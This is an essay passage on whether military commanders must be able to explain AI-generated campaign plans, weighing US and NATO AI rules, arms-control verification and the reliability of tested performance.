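None of the main US and NATO rules requires a commander to be able to explain an AI's plan. The Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. But the directive applies to weapons, so it does not cover software that only recommends a campaign plan.

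The ethical principles that the department adopted in 2020 apply to military AI more widely. The "traceable" principle says that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that others should be able to audit the methods and data sources. The "reliable" principle says that systems should be tested within a clearly defined use. An army could meet both principles with a planner whose individual plans nobody understands, if it had documented the planner's training and tested the results.

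The principles that NATO allies agreed in 2021 come closer to requiring an explanation. The allies listed "explainability and traceability" together and called for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". The word "appropriately" lets each country decide how much understanding is enough and who needs it. An engineer who can trace every input to a plan understands it in some sense, as does a general who knows why it should work, but only the general could tell when events have made it obsolete.

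The rules also work only if somebody can carry out a convincing test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with missiles covered by a Cold War treaty. The banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could accept the reading without trusting each other. Fujimoto and Benz say that there is no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour by AI in advance, and that methods for reading a network's internals are not yet mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

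### Whether command requires understanding

One argument for requiring commanders to understand a plan is that someone has to decide whether surprises matter once it is under way. An officer who knows that a march depends on finding food along the way will turn back if the farms are empty, but one who knows only that the plan usually wins in simulation may carry on. The AI could recommend a change, but the officer would have to take that on trust too, and might have lost contact with the AI by then.

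There is also a legal argument for requiring some explanation. The law of war forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage expected, and a commander who cannot say what a strike is for seems unable to make that judgement. The commander would need to know at least the purpose of each strike, which a bare list of actions does not provide, but would not need to know why the planner preferred that strike to the alternatives.

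The case for relying on tested performance is that commanders already do. They act on weather forecasts whose mathematics they cannot follow, and approve plans by trusted subordinates without checking every detail. Hill and Blair say that the military has long understood trust as earned through results, as Grant earned Sherman's trust.

Grant, however, understood his own plan. He could change it when conditions changed and answer for it if it failed, so Sherman's ignorance did limited harm. If a commander approves an AI's plan that nobody can explain, nobody in the chain of command can adapt it or answer for it as Grant could. A subordinate is also easier to judge from a record than a program is. People who are excellent at a job seldom make errors that a novice would spot, but KataGo made such errors. An enemy might also find a program's weaknesses by practising against a copy of it, which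 is impossible with a human officer.

The argument for tested performance is strongest where there are many tests. If a planner fails once in every 100 attempts, the chance that it gets through 300 without a failure is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

If a planner succeeds 300 times in a row, that is reasonable evidence that its failure rate is below 1 per cent, as long as future problems resemble the tests. An air force could collect 300 results for rerouting aircraft fairly quickly, and it would then matter little whether anyone could explain each route. No army will fight 300 campaigns with the same planner, and 300 simulated campaigns would test the simulator's assumptions as much as the planner. Before approving a campaign plan, a commander should therefore at least know which assumptions it depends on and have someone watching for signs that they are false.
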